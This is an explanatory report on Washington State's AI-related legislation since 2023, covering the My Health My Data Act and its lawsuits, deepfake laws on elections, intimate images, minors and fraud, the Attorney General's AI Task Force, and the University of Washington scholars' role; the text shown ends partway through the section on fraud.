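# Washington State's AI laws since 2023: health data, deepfakes and the Attorney General's task force

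## How Washington regulates AI, and the part played by University of Washington scholars

Washington State has no general law on artificial intelligence or privacy. Since 2023, its Legislature has instead passed ten laws on specific subjects: health data, fabricated images and voices, companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, and license plate cameras.

| Year | Bill | Subject |
|---|---|---|
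| 2023 | HB 1155 | Consent for collecting, sharing and selling consumer health data (the My Health My Data Act) |
| 2023 | SB 5152 | Disclosure of synthetic media in election advertising |
| 2024 | SB 5838 | Creation of the state's AI Task Force |
| 2024 | HB 1999 | Fabricated intimate images |
| 2025 | HB 1205 | Criminal use of a forged digital likeness |
| 2026 | HB 2225 | Companion chatbots (in force January 1, 2027) |
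| 2026 | SB 5395 | Health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage |
| 2026 | SB 6002 | Government use of license plate readers |
| 2026 | SB 5105 | Fabricated sexual images of minors |
| 2026 | HB 1170 | Telling users when AI made or altered content (in force February 1, 2027) |

Not all ten are strictly AI laws. The health-data act also covers companies that don't use AI, and SB 5838 only set up a study group, so counts differ. According to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026), the state had no major AI regulation in March 2026, and GeekWire called that spring's laws Washington's first AI regulations. Both descriptions are accurate only if deepfake laws are excluded, since three were already in force.

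### How a bill becomes law, or doesn't

The Legislature works in two-year cycles. The session in the odd-numbered year runs up to 105 days. The session in the even-numbered year lasts only 60, as the privacy advocate Jon Pincus notes in The Nexus of Privacy's *2026 Washington state legislature* (2026). A bill that stalls in the first year stays alive for the second. When the cycle ends, every bill that has not passed dies and the numbering starts again, so a search of old records can turn up an unrelated bill with the same number. For example, the SB 5105 that passed in 2026 is unrelated to the SB 5105 of January 2023, a bill on digital driver's licenses recorded in The Nexus of Privacy's *The session's in high gear*.

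Most bills that fail in the Washington legislature fail because they miss a deadline. In 2023, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *A watered-down substitute advances*, a bill generally had to clear its first committee by February 17 and win a floor vote in its own chamber by March 8. It then had about a month to get through the other chamber. A bill can therefore fail without anyone voting against it.

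According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), a House committee heard HB 1170 on January 17, 2025 and approved it on January 28, but the bill went no further that year. The same committee took it up again on January 14, 2026, and the House passed it 56 to 37 on February 13. Two Senate committees then heard and amended it within ten days, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). The full Senate passed it 46 to 3 on March 4, and the House accepted the Senate's changes a week later, 55 to 38. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24. SB 5105 and SB 5395 also date from 2025 and passed in 2026.

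The letters before a bill's number show how its text was revised. The Task Force bill, E2SSB 5838 (2024), is an Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill. A "substitute" is a new version that a committee writes to replace the old one, and "engrossed" means that a chamber amended the bill on the floor and clerks added the amendments to the text. The January 2024 proposal had 42 members, which was a leading worry at the first hearing, according to GeekWire's *Washington state lawmakers pass bill to create task force*. In the first substitute, the Senate's environment and technology committee cut this to an executive committee of nine. In the second, the budget committee added seats for the technology industry, community advocates, labor and law enforcement, and later amendments added more. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) lists seats that add up to 19,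 although the phrase "nine-member executive committee" still appears above the list.

At least four of the ten laws began as request legislation, meaning that a legislator sponsored them at the request of a state official. The Secretary of State requested the election law, SB 5152. Ferguson requested HB 1155 and SB 5838 as Attorney General. As governor, he requested the chatbot bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), which is marked "by request of Governor Ferguson." Much of the work on a request bill happens in an official's office before the first public hearing, so anyone using witness lists to trace outside influence can miss people who shaped the bill.

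### The privacy bill that kept failing

Washington legislators also tried to pass a general privacy law. According to JD Supra's *Washington State's 2026 Tech Legislative Agenda* (2026), successive versions of the Washington Privacy Act passed the Senate from 2019 to 2021 and then stalled. In 2023 advocates backed a different bill, the People's Privacy Act (HB 1616), which also failed. Its successor, HB 1671, cleared a House committee in February 2025 on a party-line vote of 7 to 4. Pincus, in *The People's Privacy Act (HB 1671)*, called that version somewhat weakened. The bill, which was estimated to cost the state $825,000 a year, then needed approval from the House Appropriations Committee. It carried over to 2026 and did not become law.

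The health-data act passed in the middle of this run of failures, by narrow votes of 27 to 21 in the Senate and 57 to 40 in the final House vote. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision in which the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, had given supporters a narrower and more urgent case for a privacy law. They could now point to patients who feared prosecution in their home states for care they had received in Washington. Industry witnesses complained to the House committee that the bill was "essentially an omnibus privacy legislation", according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESHB 1155* (2023). Supporters answered that health data is unlike other data and deserves more protection. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke lent the complaint some support, describing the act as "novel and expansive" and placing it in the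 line of failed general bills.

### The Consumer Protection Act, step by step

The Legislature chose to enforce HB 1155, HB 2225 and HB 1170 through the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), the state's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The other laws are enforced differently. For example, SB 5152 gives candidates their own right to sue, and HB 1999 combines criminal penalties with a civil claim under a separate act on intimate images.

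An injured person can sue under the CPA, but not simply by showing that a company behaved badly. In *Hangman Ridge Training Stables v. Safeco Title Insurance Co.* (1986) the state Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff must prove five things:

1. an unfair or deceptive act or practice;
2. that it occurred in trade or commerce;
3. that it affects the public interest;
4. an injury to the plaintiff's business or property;
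5. that the act caused the injury.

The first three elements concern the defendant's conduct, and the Legislature can settle them in advance. It did so in the health-data act by declaring that the practices the act covers vitally affect the public interest, and that any violation is an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce. Lawyers call this a *per se* violation. A plaintiff who proves that a company broke the act has therefore proved the first three elements, but she must still prove injury and causation, because those are facts about her own case.

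In 2023, industry witnesses asked the House committee to make consumers prove all five elements. The version that the House passed in March included such a requirement and limited the advance declarations to cases that the Attorney General brings. Supporters then told the Senate's law and justice committee that the bill put "potentially insurmountable barriers" in the way of people trying to hold companies accountable. The committee removed both provisions, as the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1155* (2023) records, and the House accepted the Senate's version. The section applying the CPA is now RCW 19.373.090, in the Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023).

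The injury requirement remains a serious obstacle, particularly in privacy cases. Washington courts do not treat physical injury or emotional distress as injury to "business or property", though a small loss of money, or of the use of one's property, is enough. If a company illegally sells the record of a woman's clinic visits to an advertiser, she could be frightened and humiliated and still lose her CPA claim unless she can show that the sale caused her such a loss.

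A plaintiff who gets past this can ask the court to order the company to stop, and can recover actual damages and reasonable attorneys' fees. The court may also increase the damages, up to a limit that Troutman Pepper Locke gives as the lesser of $25,000 or three times the actual damages. Under that formula, a $5,000 loss can bring an award of $15,000, while a $10,000 loss can bring no more than $25,000. The limit applies only to the increase, so someone who proves a $60,000 loss can still recover all of it. Most individual privacy claims involve small sums, and the attorneys' fees are probably what makes a lawyer willing to take the case.

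The Attorney General's office can investigate on its own initiative and sue on behalf of the state or individuals in it. Unlike a private plaintiff, it does not have to prove injury to anyone's business or property, so it is the only realistic enforcer when a violation causes no financial loss. It can ask a court for an injunction, repayment to consumers and civil penalties.

### What University of Washington scholars did

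The clearest case of research at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle influencing one of the ten laws came from outside the two programs where one might expect it. One is the law school's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic, where second- and third-year students do policy work under a professor's direction. The other is the Tech Policy Lab, a research group that combines law, information science and computer science.

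Research from the UW Center for Human Rights contributed to SB 6002, a law on automated license plate readers, which are cameras that log passing cars. Police agencies can share the logs with one another. The center had already warned that the data could reveal who visits abortion clinics in the state. In October 2025 it published a second report, which concluded that weak rules had let immigration enforcement agencies reach the data, in some cases without the knowledge of the agency that collected it, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Washington Senate passes bill regulating license plate reader data* (2026). At the bill's hearing on January 20, 2026, its sponsor, Senator Yasmin Trudeau, cited a recent UW report on this access as a major reason for the bill, as Diamond reported in *Lawmakers move to regulate license plate cameras* (2026). In testimony published as The Nexus of Privacy's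 *SB 6002 / HB 2332 (Driver Privacy Act, regulating Flock and other ALPRs)*, Pincus said that the report had "galvanized widespread opposition" to the cameras.

Trudeau named the report as her reason for sponsoring the bill, which is about as strong as evidence of academic influence gets, but this explains why the bill existed and doesn't show who wrote its terms. She consulted widely, including with cities, which had their own complaint. They were handling numerous public records requests for the camera data, at some cost, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026).

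Legislative staff's bill reports for the laws of 2023 and 2024 list who testified and for whom. The House and Senate lists for HB 1155 include no witness with a UW affiliation. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 5152* (2023) lists three witnesses: the sponsor, the Secretary of State and an official of the Public Disclosure Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator. Witnesses on HB 1999 included police, prosecutors and trial lawyers, but neither the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1999* (2024) nor its *Senate Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024) lists anyone under UW. The only university witness in the Senate hearings on SB 5838 was the legislative liaison of the graduate students' association at Washington State University, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5838* (2024). These lists don't rule out UW involvement,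 because some witnesses gave no affiliation and professors can advise legislators outside hearings.

The clinic worked on the health-data act only after it had passed. In the 2023–24 school year, five students under Professor William Covington worked with the act's sponsor, Representative Vandana Slatter, on a pamphlet explaining it to the public, for places such as county libraries and the campus health center. UW School of Law's *My Health My Data* describes the project and reports that the students found the definition of "consumer health data" ambiguous and worried that private lawsuits might burden the courts. The Tech Policy Lab is linked to the act through the same pamphlet, since three of the students took part in the lab's programs and Covington was a faculty associate, as Tech Policy Lab's *TPL students work to protect residents' health data* (2024) notes. Because the pamphlet was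 public education about a law already passed, neither the clinic nor the lab should get credit for the act itself.

UW School of Law's *Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic* credits the clinic's students with contributing to the passage of HB 1788, a bill against "revenge porn" earlier than HB 1999, and with supporting HB 2970, on autonomous vehicles. HB 1788 and HB 1999 cover similar subjects, but they are separate bills, and there is no known record of the clinic working on HB 1999.

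The clinic contributed directly to the Task Force's work. The Attorney General's Office asked it for background research, which eight students did under Professor Jevan Hutson, who had by then become the clinic's director. One student summarized civil rights laws and how agencies enforce them. Another built a spreadsheet of AI bills in other states, including those that governors vetoed and those that never left committee. Others researched foreign regulation and harms such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. The office thanked the clinic in the December 2024 report for "invaluable research assistance", according to UW School of Law's *UW Law Students Help Shape Washington's AI Policy*. No published source ties a particular recommendation or statute to a particular student memo.

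Magdalena Balazinska, director of UW's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering, had the most formal role of any UW scholar. SB 5838 reserved one seat for universities or research institutions, and she held it, according to the member list of the Washington State Attorney General's Office. She also chaired the subcommittees on education and healthcare, which gave her some say over what the Task Force studied as well as a vote. How much of the final text is hers is unknown. (UW set up an AI task force of its own in February 2024, for university strategy, and the two are easy to confuse.)

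Ryan Calo, a UW law professor who co-founded the Tech Policy Lab, was not a member of the task force. After its final report was released in July 2026, he spoke at a public panel on the report, which GeekWire covered. He gave his interpretation of the new chatbot law and said he was not sure that the recommendations dealt with redistribution, meaning who should pay for the costs that AI imposes. The Legislature had passed the 2026 laws by then, so his remarks there could not have shaped them.

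Katie Davis, of UW's Center for Digital Youth, commented on the chatbot bill in The Daily Herald while legislators were considering it, but her comment was not testimony. The university also tracked the bill, and the University of Washington's *2026 Session Bill Summary* (2026) lists both HB 2225 and SB 6002 among the legislation it followed. There is no known record of the clinic, the lab or a UW law professor drafting, testifying or advising on HB 1205, SB 5395, SB 5105 or HB 1170.

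## What the My Health My Data Act protects and requires

The My Health My Data Act (HB 1155, now chapter 19.373 RCW) regulates health information that federal medical privacy law does not protect. A company generally needs a person's consent to collect or share this information, and a signed authorization to sell it. Governor Jay Inslee signed the act on April 27, 2023.

HIPAA, a 1996 federal law, applies only to certain holders of health data, mainly health care providers and insurers. It protects what a woman tells her doctor about a late period, but usually not the same information typed into a period-tracking app. The Washington State Legislature described this gap in the findings of the My Health My Data Act and gave "certain apps and websites" as examples of businesses outside HIPAA.

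The gap became more dangerous after *Dobbs*. Goldstein-Street (2025) reported in *Lawsuit against Amazon provides first test of WA's health data privacy law* that experts had warned that data from period-tracking apps could help penalize people seeking an abortion. But the act covers far more than reproductive care.

### What counts as consumer health data

The My Health My Data Act covers personal information that identifies a consumer's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status." Information is personal if someone could reasonably link it to a particular consumer. It doesn't have to include a name, since a cookie ID, an IP address or a device identifier is enough.

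The act lists thirteen kinds of information that count as health status, among them diagnoses, surgeries, symptoms, vital signs, prescribed medication and genetic data. The list also covers information on reproductive, sexual and gender-affirming care, including a person's efforts to research that care, so a web search can qualify.

The Act also counts biometric data as consumer health data, even though a fingerprint, for example, reveals almost nothing about a person's health. Biometric data means measurements of a person's body or behavior that identify them, such as fingerprints, typing rhythms, a way of walking, or face images and voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template. On a plain reading, a company that uses face scans to log customers in holds consumer health data.

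The act covers precise location data, meaning data accurate to within 1,750 feet (about a third of a mile), if it could reasonably indicate that someone was trying to get health services or supplies.

The act's direct link to AI is its last category, which covers health information that a company derives from non-health information "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". If a company runs a model on someone's purchases to estimate whether that person has diabetes, the estimate is health data even though the purchases were not. The act also defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving, so the company collects health data when it runs the model. The consent rules therefore apply even if the customer never told the company anything about her health.

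The definition excludes deidentified data, information that is lawfully public, and research in the public interest that an independent ethics board oversees.

### What companies must do

A company that handles consumer health data must publish a separate privacy policy for that data. The policy must state what kinds of data the company collects, where the data come from, why the company wants them, and which kinds of outside companies and which specific affiliates receive them. A link to the policy must appear on the company's homepage, which the act defines to include any web page that collects personal information. The Washington State Attorney General's Office states in its published answers about the act, *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), that the link must be separate from any other link and that the policy may not contain extra material. A paragraph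 in the company's general privacy policy is therefore not enough.

A company may collect health data only if the consumer consents to the collection for a stated purpose or requests a product or service that requires it. Sharing the data requires separate consent, unless the sharing is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. A sleep app can record its user's sleep without asking for consent because she installed it for that purpose, but it can't give the records to an advertiser on that basis. Consent must be opt-in. Accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up, or clicking a button because of a deceptive design doesn't count.

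Selling health data is harder still, because the consumer must sign an authorization that identifies the data, the seller, the buyer and the purpose. The authorization expires after one year, and it is invalid if the company refused to provide a service without it. A "sale" includes an exchange for anything of value, not only money, so some arrangements with advertising companies could qualify. Castic and Slater, privacy lawyers who advise businesses, warn in *Washington Marijuana Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* that such authorizations may be impractical to obtain on a website or in an app. If they are right, the rule effectively bans much of this trade.

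Consumers can ask whether a company has their health data, obtain it, and get a list of every third party and affiliate that received it, with contact details. They can also withdraw consent and have the data deleted. When a consumer requests deletion, the company must notify everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete it too. The company has 45 days to act, which it can extend once by another 45, and up to six months to delete data from its backups.

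Consumers' right to have their health data deleted appears to conflict with a rule that buyers and sellers keep each sale authorization for six years, because the authorization describes the data. The Attorney General says a company can keep the authorization and black out the description.

The last duty applies to everyone, including individuals. Nobody may set up a geofence, a virtual boundary that detects phones, around a place that provides in-person health care in order to track people seeking care, collect their health data or send them messages about it. The ban applies even if people consent. The act defines a geofence as a boundary within 2,000 feet of the property, so a boundary half a mile away would not count. Location data that a company gathered with it could still be consumer health data and require consent.

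### Who must comply, and since when

The act covers any legal entity that does business in Washington, or aims products or services at consumers there, and decides how and why to process consumer health data. It sets no minimum size and does not exempt nonprofits. A "small business", which in most cases means one that handles the health data of fewer than 100,000 consumers a year, had three extra months to comply but has the same duties.

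The act defines a "consumer" as a Washington resident or anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, which can include people who have never been there. Collecting includes any kind of processing. Baker McKenzie's *Four takeaways from the Washington State Attorney General's guidance* (2023) explains how this wording raised the question of whether merely storing data in Washington would bring a company under the act. The Attorney General says it would not. But a company that analyzes an Ohio resident's health data in Seattle probably owes her the same duties as it owes a Washington resident. Employees acting in their jobs are not consumers.

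Most of the act's exemptions apply to types of data, not whole organizations. They cover medical records under HIPAA or the state's medical records law, and personal information governed by federal laws on financial privacy, credit reporting and student records. A hospital could therefore be exempt for its patient files but still have duties for some of the data its public website gathers. Companies may also use health data to prevent fraud or security breaches, but they must be able to prove that they used it for that purpose. The act does not cover government agencies, tribal nations or contractors processing data for an agency, which is one reason police license plate cameras near clinics needed a separate law.

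The geofence ban took effect on July 23, 2023. Most other duties began on March 31, 2024 for larger companies and on June 30, 2024 for small businesses. Hintze Law's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) warned that a drafting error might have brought some provisions into force much sooner. In the consent section, for example, the March date is attached to the rule on collecting data but not to the rule on sharing it. The Attorney General's Office answered that each date applies to the whole section where it appears.

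### Testing the definition

The Attorney General's answers also clarify some points that the statute leaves ambiguous, but they don't bind the courts. A judge might still defer to them, including in private suits, according to WilmerHale's *Washington AG's Office Releases New Guidance* (2023).

Buying toilet paper or deodorant does not ordinarily create consumer health data, even though the act's list includes "bodily functions." An app that tracks digestion or perspiration does collect such data. The Washington State Attorney General's Office treats non-prescription medicine like toiletries, so a purchase counts only if the company infers something about the buyer's health from it. The statute may be stricter for some products. Its definition of reproductive health services includes buying medication and does not require a prescription, so a record of someone buying an over-the-counter morning-after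 pill could be health data without any inference. This is an interpretation of the text, and the office's published answers don't address the question.

The act applies most clearly to AI when a model predicts pregnancy from purchases. The Attorney General's Office cites 2012 media reports about a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score", and concludes that the act protects such a score. The act does not cover the same purchase records if the retailer never uses them to infer anyone's health.

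An advertising model can learn to show prenatal vitamins to the shoppers most likely to buy them without labeling anyone pregnant. The act's reference to "proxy" and "emergent" data suggests that the Legislature wanted to cover such a system. But the act covers this data only if the company processes it "to associate or identify" a person with a health condition, and the company could argue that it only predicted a purchase. Neither the statute nor the Attorney General's answers settle whether the act applies.

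The published answers also don't cover symptoms described to a general-purpose chatbot, so this analysis is inferred from the statute. Symptoms are on the act's list, and an account or IP address links the message to a person, so a user's description of her own chest pains is very likely consumer health data. HIPAA would not normally apply, because the chatbot company is not her doctor. The company can process the message to answer her, since she asked for that service. Using the conversation to train a new model or choose advertisements is hard to justify as necessary for the answer, so it would probably need her consent. If she later asks for deletion, the company must remove the conversation from its records, but the act doesn't address models already trained on it.

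A phone near a clinic is the most uncertain of these cases, and the published answers again offer no guidance. Ordinary GPS readings are easily precise enough, so the case depends on whether they could "reasonably indicate" an attempt to get care. Readings from an hour inside an abortion clinic surely could, but a few seconds of readings from a bus passing it probably could not. A reading that places a phone somewhere on a block with a clinic, a café and forty apartments is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on what other data the company has.

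### The lawsuits

Cassaundra Maxwell, of Lake Stevens, Washington, filed the first suit under the act on February 10, 2025, against Amazon and its advertising subsidiary in federal court in Seattle. In Keller Rohrback's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), she alleges that more than 10,000 apps contain Amazon's software development kit, a package of ready-made code that app makers use to show ads, and that the kit secretly sends Amazon the phone's time-stamped coordinates and advertising ID. If so, a user who shares her location with a weather app is also sharing it with Amazon. Maxwell used the Weather Channel and OfferUp apps. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose data Amazon obtained this way, and she also brings claims under federal wiretapping and computer-fraud laws.

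Amazon denies the allegations. A spokesperson told Goldstein-Street that the company's contracts forbid app publishers from sending it consumer health data, that it has long barred them from sending precise location or biometric data, and that it immediately discards any it receives by accident.

The health-data claim is the least developed part of the complaint. It is eight short paragraphs long, and the key paragraph mostly repeats the statute. Maxwell alleges that Amazon collected biometric data, but she lists only coordinates and advertising IDs as data the kit gathers. She doesn't mention visiting a clinic or pharmacy herself. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington's My Health My Data Privacy Law* notes that she doesn't allege that Amazon tied locations to individuals or identified medical facilities. If the court accepted her claim as it stands, almost any collection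 of precise location data might fall under the act.

There is no known ruling on the claim. Law360's *In re Amazon Ads SDK Litigation* (2025) lists a case over the same software development kit before Judge Barbara Rothstein, who is also assigned Maxwell's case. The title suggests that the court has combined several suits.

The suit against Uncle Ike's, a Seattle-area cannabis retailer, fits the act better. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the retailer's website shared customers' information with Google and others through tracking tools. They say the retailer configured the tools to send more than the default data, including the products people bought, their appointments for medical marijuana cards and the entry of card numbers. They also say the retailer's privacy policy promised to keep this information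 private.

The appointments are probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, since the act covers data that identifies someone seeking health care. An ordinary cannabis purchase looks more like the non-prescription medicine in the Attorney General's answers, and the act would cover it only if someone drew a health inference from it. This case has no known ruling either, and Uncle Ike's has no known published defense.

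Castic and Slater also mention claims against other companies, but describe them as "something of an afterthought" in suits mainly about other issues. The Attorney General is not known to have brought an enforcement action under the act.

### Is the act too broad?

Lawyers for businesses have objected to the act's breadth since it passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Confused About the Washington My Health My Data Act?* (2023) argues that its vague definitions could cover far more than ordinary health data and apply to people with little evident connection to Washington. Hintze Law suggests that the definition of consumer health data could capture virtually any personal data. A cautious company might then ask for consent everywhere, which could lead to consent fatigue, where people see so many requests that they click yes without reading them. Lawyers also feared a surge of class actions, and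 WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) compares that risk to earlier surges under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

Supporters reply that people currently have no say. In *Recent poll showed supermajority support*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, the act's sponsor, Representative Vandana Slatter, said of data collection by apps and health trackers, "There is no way to consent or even know about it." The inference clause also gives supporters a good argument for a broad law. If the act covered only data that sounds medical, a retailer could use other data to predict its customers' pregnancies and have no duties to them under the act.

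Early predictions of heavy litigation look exaggerated so far. Byte Back's *Washington My Health My Data* notes that more than ten months passed between the act's main effective date and Maxwell's suit. Some companies may have complied, but the most likely limit on lawsuits is the Consumer Protection Act's requirement that plaintiffs prove injury to their business or property. The Illinois biometric data law has no such requirement and gives plaintiffs a fixed sum for each violation.

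Both sets of plaintiffs try to meet this requirement by arguing that their data has a market value, which they lost when the company took it. The Uncle Ike's plaintiffs add that they didn't get the full value of the services they paid for, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. That is closer to an ordinary financial loss. Seattle's federal court has ruled both ways on similar theories in cases under the Consumer Protection Act alone. In May 2024 it dismissed a claim against Overlake hospital over tracking on its website because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged such an injury, according to Inside Class Actions' *Washington Federal Court Dismisses Privacy Claims Involving Hospital Website* (2024). Six months later, in *Castillo v. Costco*, it accepted a theory of harm much like Maxwell's, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025).

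Few suits have been filed, but the objection to the act's breadth remains, because companies must still decide what to do about face scans, location data and advertising models with only a short set of non-binding answers to guide them. The injury requirement for private suits also weakens the supporters' case, because it leaves much of the enforcement to the Attorney General. If judges accept lost data value as an injury to property, private suits will become much easier to bring, and the dispute over the act's vague terms will matter much more.

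## Deepfakes in elections, intimate images and fraud

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video of a person. Washington's Legislature wrote a separate legal definition for each harm it wanted to prevent, so a fake that is illegal under one law can be lawful under another.

| Law | What counts as a fake | What the defendant must know or intend | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 5152 (2023), elections | A realistic but false image, audio or video of a real person that gives a fundamentally different impression from the original | Nothing, as long as someone manipulated the media intentionally | The candidate shown |
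| HB 1999 (2024), intimate images | A digitally made or altered image of an identifiable person, nude or in sexual conduct that did not happen | Shares it knowingly, and at least should know that the person did not consent and that sharing would cause harm | Prosecutors and the person shown |
| HB 1999 and SB 5105 (2026), minors | A realistic digital depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, if the minor is identifiable or the image is obscene | Knowingly deals in it or possesses it, or intentionally views it online | Prosecutors |
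| HB 1205 (2025), fraud and harassment | A fake of an actual person that is indistinguishable from a genuine image or recording and likely to deceive | Knowingly passes it off as genuine, intending to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or for another unlawful purpose | Prosecutors |
| HB 1170 (2026), labeling | Any image, audio or video that a large AI system created or materially altered | Nothing | The Attorney General |

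### Elections

SB 5152 followed similar bills that failed in 2020 and 2022. The 2022 bill would also have required a disclosure on synthetic media in campaign communications. It passed its first chamber but died that March, according to BillTrack50. SB 5152 passed the Senate 35 to 13 and the House 67 to 30, and took effect in July 2023. On January 1, 2026, the state moved the law from chapter 42.62 RCW to chapter 29B.35, so older articles cite the former number.

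Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 29B.35 RCW*, synthetic media must appear to a reasonable person to show a real individual doing or saying something that did not happen. It must also give the reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the "unaltered, original version" would. Brightening a photograph of a candidate therefore doesn't make it synthetic media. The reference to an original version is a weak point, because a video that an AI system generates from a written prompt has none, and a sponsor could argue that the law covers only doctored recordings. A court would probably reject this argument, since the Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5152* (2023) describes newly generated speech as part of the problem.

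The law applies only to electioneering communications, a term from campaign finance law, and only within 60 days of an election. A candidate can ask a court to stop publication and can sue the sponsor for damages. The candidate must prove the use of synthetic media by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The court may make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so a candidate who sues on a doubtful claim risks having to pay them. The Public Disclosure Commission writes rules under the law but has no power to punish violations.

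She does not have to prove that the sponsor meant to deceive. The House companion bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1442* (2023), originally required "actual malice", which in election law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. The enacted law does not require this, so a campaign that buys an ad from a contractor and believes the footage is real could still be liable.

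The sponsor has a complete defense if the ad carries the sentence "This video has been manipulated", or the same sentence with "image" or "audio". In a video the sentence must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. In an audio ad a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. Under a 2024 commission rule (Washington State Legislature, *WAC 390-18-035*), this label does not replace the usual notice of who sponsored the ad.

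Broadcasters and websites are normally not liable, largely because of federal law. Broadcasters may not censor candidates' ads, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. Washington's law repeats Section 230's central sentence almost word for word. A website or newspaper becomes liable only if it removes the label or itself turns the ad into synthetic media.

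If a deepfake ad shows a candidate for mayor admitting to bribery but keeps the required label on screen throughout, she has no claim under SB 5152, even if many voters believe it. She could still sue for defamation. If the label disappears after three seconds, the ad's sponsor can't use it as a defense under SB 5152.

Parody is a harder case because the law has no exception for it. A crude cartoon of a candidate isn't realistic, but a comedian's video with a cloned voice might be. The first part of the definition could require that a reasonable person would be fooled, or only that they would recognize the candidate in a scene that never happened. Under the second reading, a comedian may have to label a parody even if it would fool nobody.

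Only a candidate whose own appearance, action or speech has been altered can sue under the law. If someone generated a video of an election worker shredding ballots, with no candidate in it, and ran it the day before the vote, nobody could sue under it, including the worker and the voters.

### Intimate images

HB 1999 passed the House 95 to 0 and the Senate 49 to 0. Washington already punished people who shared real intimate images without consent. But Russell Brown, who leads the state association of prosecutors, said in Crosscut's *WA bill would add explicit deepfakes to child pornography laws* (2024) that a person who put someone's real face on explicit material could escape the existing law.

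For images of adults, the law criminalizes sharing a fake but not making one and keeping it private. A first offense is a gross misdemeanor, with up to 364 days in jail and a $5,000 fine, and a later offense is a class C felony, with up to five years in prison. People under 18 are guilty only if they shared the image intentionally and maliciously, so a teenager who thoughtlessly forwards a fake nude of an adult doesn't commit this crime. The law also exempts disclosures in the public interest, such as reporting a crime.

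The person shown can also sue under the state's Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act. Consent is a defense only if that person gave it in writing. Damages can cover emotional distress, which makes this claim much more useful to most victims than one under the Consumer Protection Act. Labeling the image as fake would probably not help the defendant, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real.

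### The "identifiable minor" gap

HB 1999 also extended the state's child pornography laws to fabricated images, but only if the minor was identifiable, and prosecutors had to establish who the victim was. This left out images of children who do not exist, which AI systems can now generate realistically. Supporters of a change told a House committee that even minor edits to photographs of real abuse might also allow an offender to avoid prosecution, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2ESSB 5105* (2026).

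In December 2024 the Task Force recommended removing the word "identifiable". Senator Tina Orwall, who had sponsored HB 1999 in the House, sponsored SB 5105 to close the gap. A House committee approved the bill in March 2025, and both chambers passed it unanimously in 2026, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA bill to strengthen laws against child sex abuse heads to governor's desk*. It took effect on June 11.

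The Washington State Legislature's *Second Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5105* (2025) makes a fabricated depiction illegal if the minor is identifiable or if the image is obscene. An image is obscene if, by community standards, it appeals as a whole to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex and shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors who rely on obscenity don't have to prove that the child exists, but they must still establish the victim's identity if they rely on identifiability.

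The reason for this compromise is constitutional. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, because making them harmed no real child. Defense lawyers told the House committee that SB 5105 repeated the error. Supporters answered that the federal ban had no obscenity test, and that courts had upheld a later federal law that included one.

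The supporters' answer is convincing for people who distribute obscene images, since the First Amendment does not protect distribution, but it is less convincing for private possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The Court later allowed states to punish possession of child pornography, but its reasoning depended on the abuse of real children. A defendant who kept wholly AI-generated images to himself would therefore have a serious argument against SB 5105.

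An adult who deals in or possesses these images commits a class B felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Offenders under 18 face lower penalties for images of other teenagers. For example, a 15-year-old who circulates a fabricated image of a 14-year-old commits a misdemeanor or gross misdemeanor, depending on what the image shows, while one who only possesses it commits no crime under these laws. SB 5105 also gave prosecutors ten years to bring most of these felony charges, up from three.

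The law provides defenses for police investigations, certain medical treatment, and research that a university has approved in writing. A company testing whether its own image generator will produce such material has no research defense unless it works with a university.

### Fraud and harassment

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) added deepfakes to the crime of criminal impersonation in the second degree, a gross misdemeanor. It passed the House 90 to 7 and the Senate 43 to 6, and took effect on July 27, 2025. The law exempts satire, commentary, news and other matters of public interest. It also protects websites and phone companies from liability based solely on content someone else provides.

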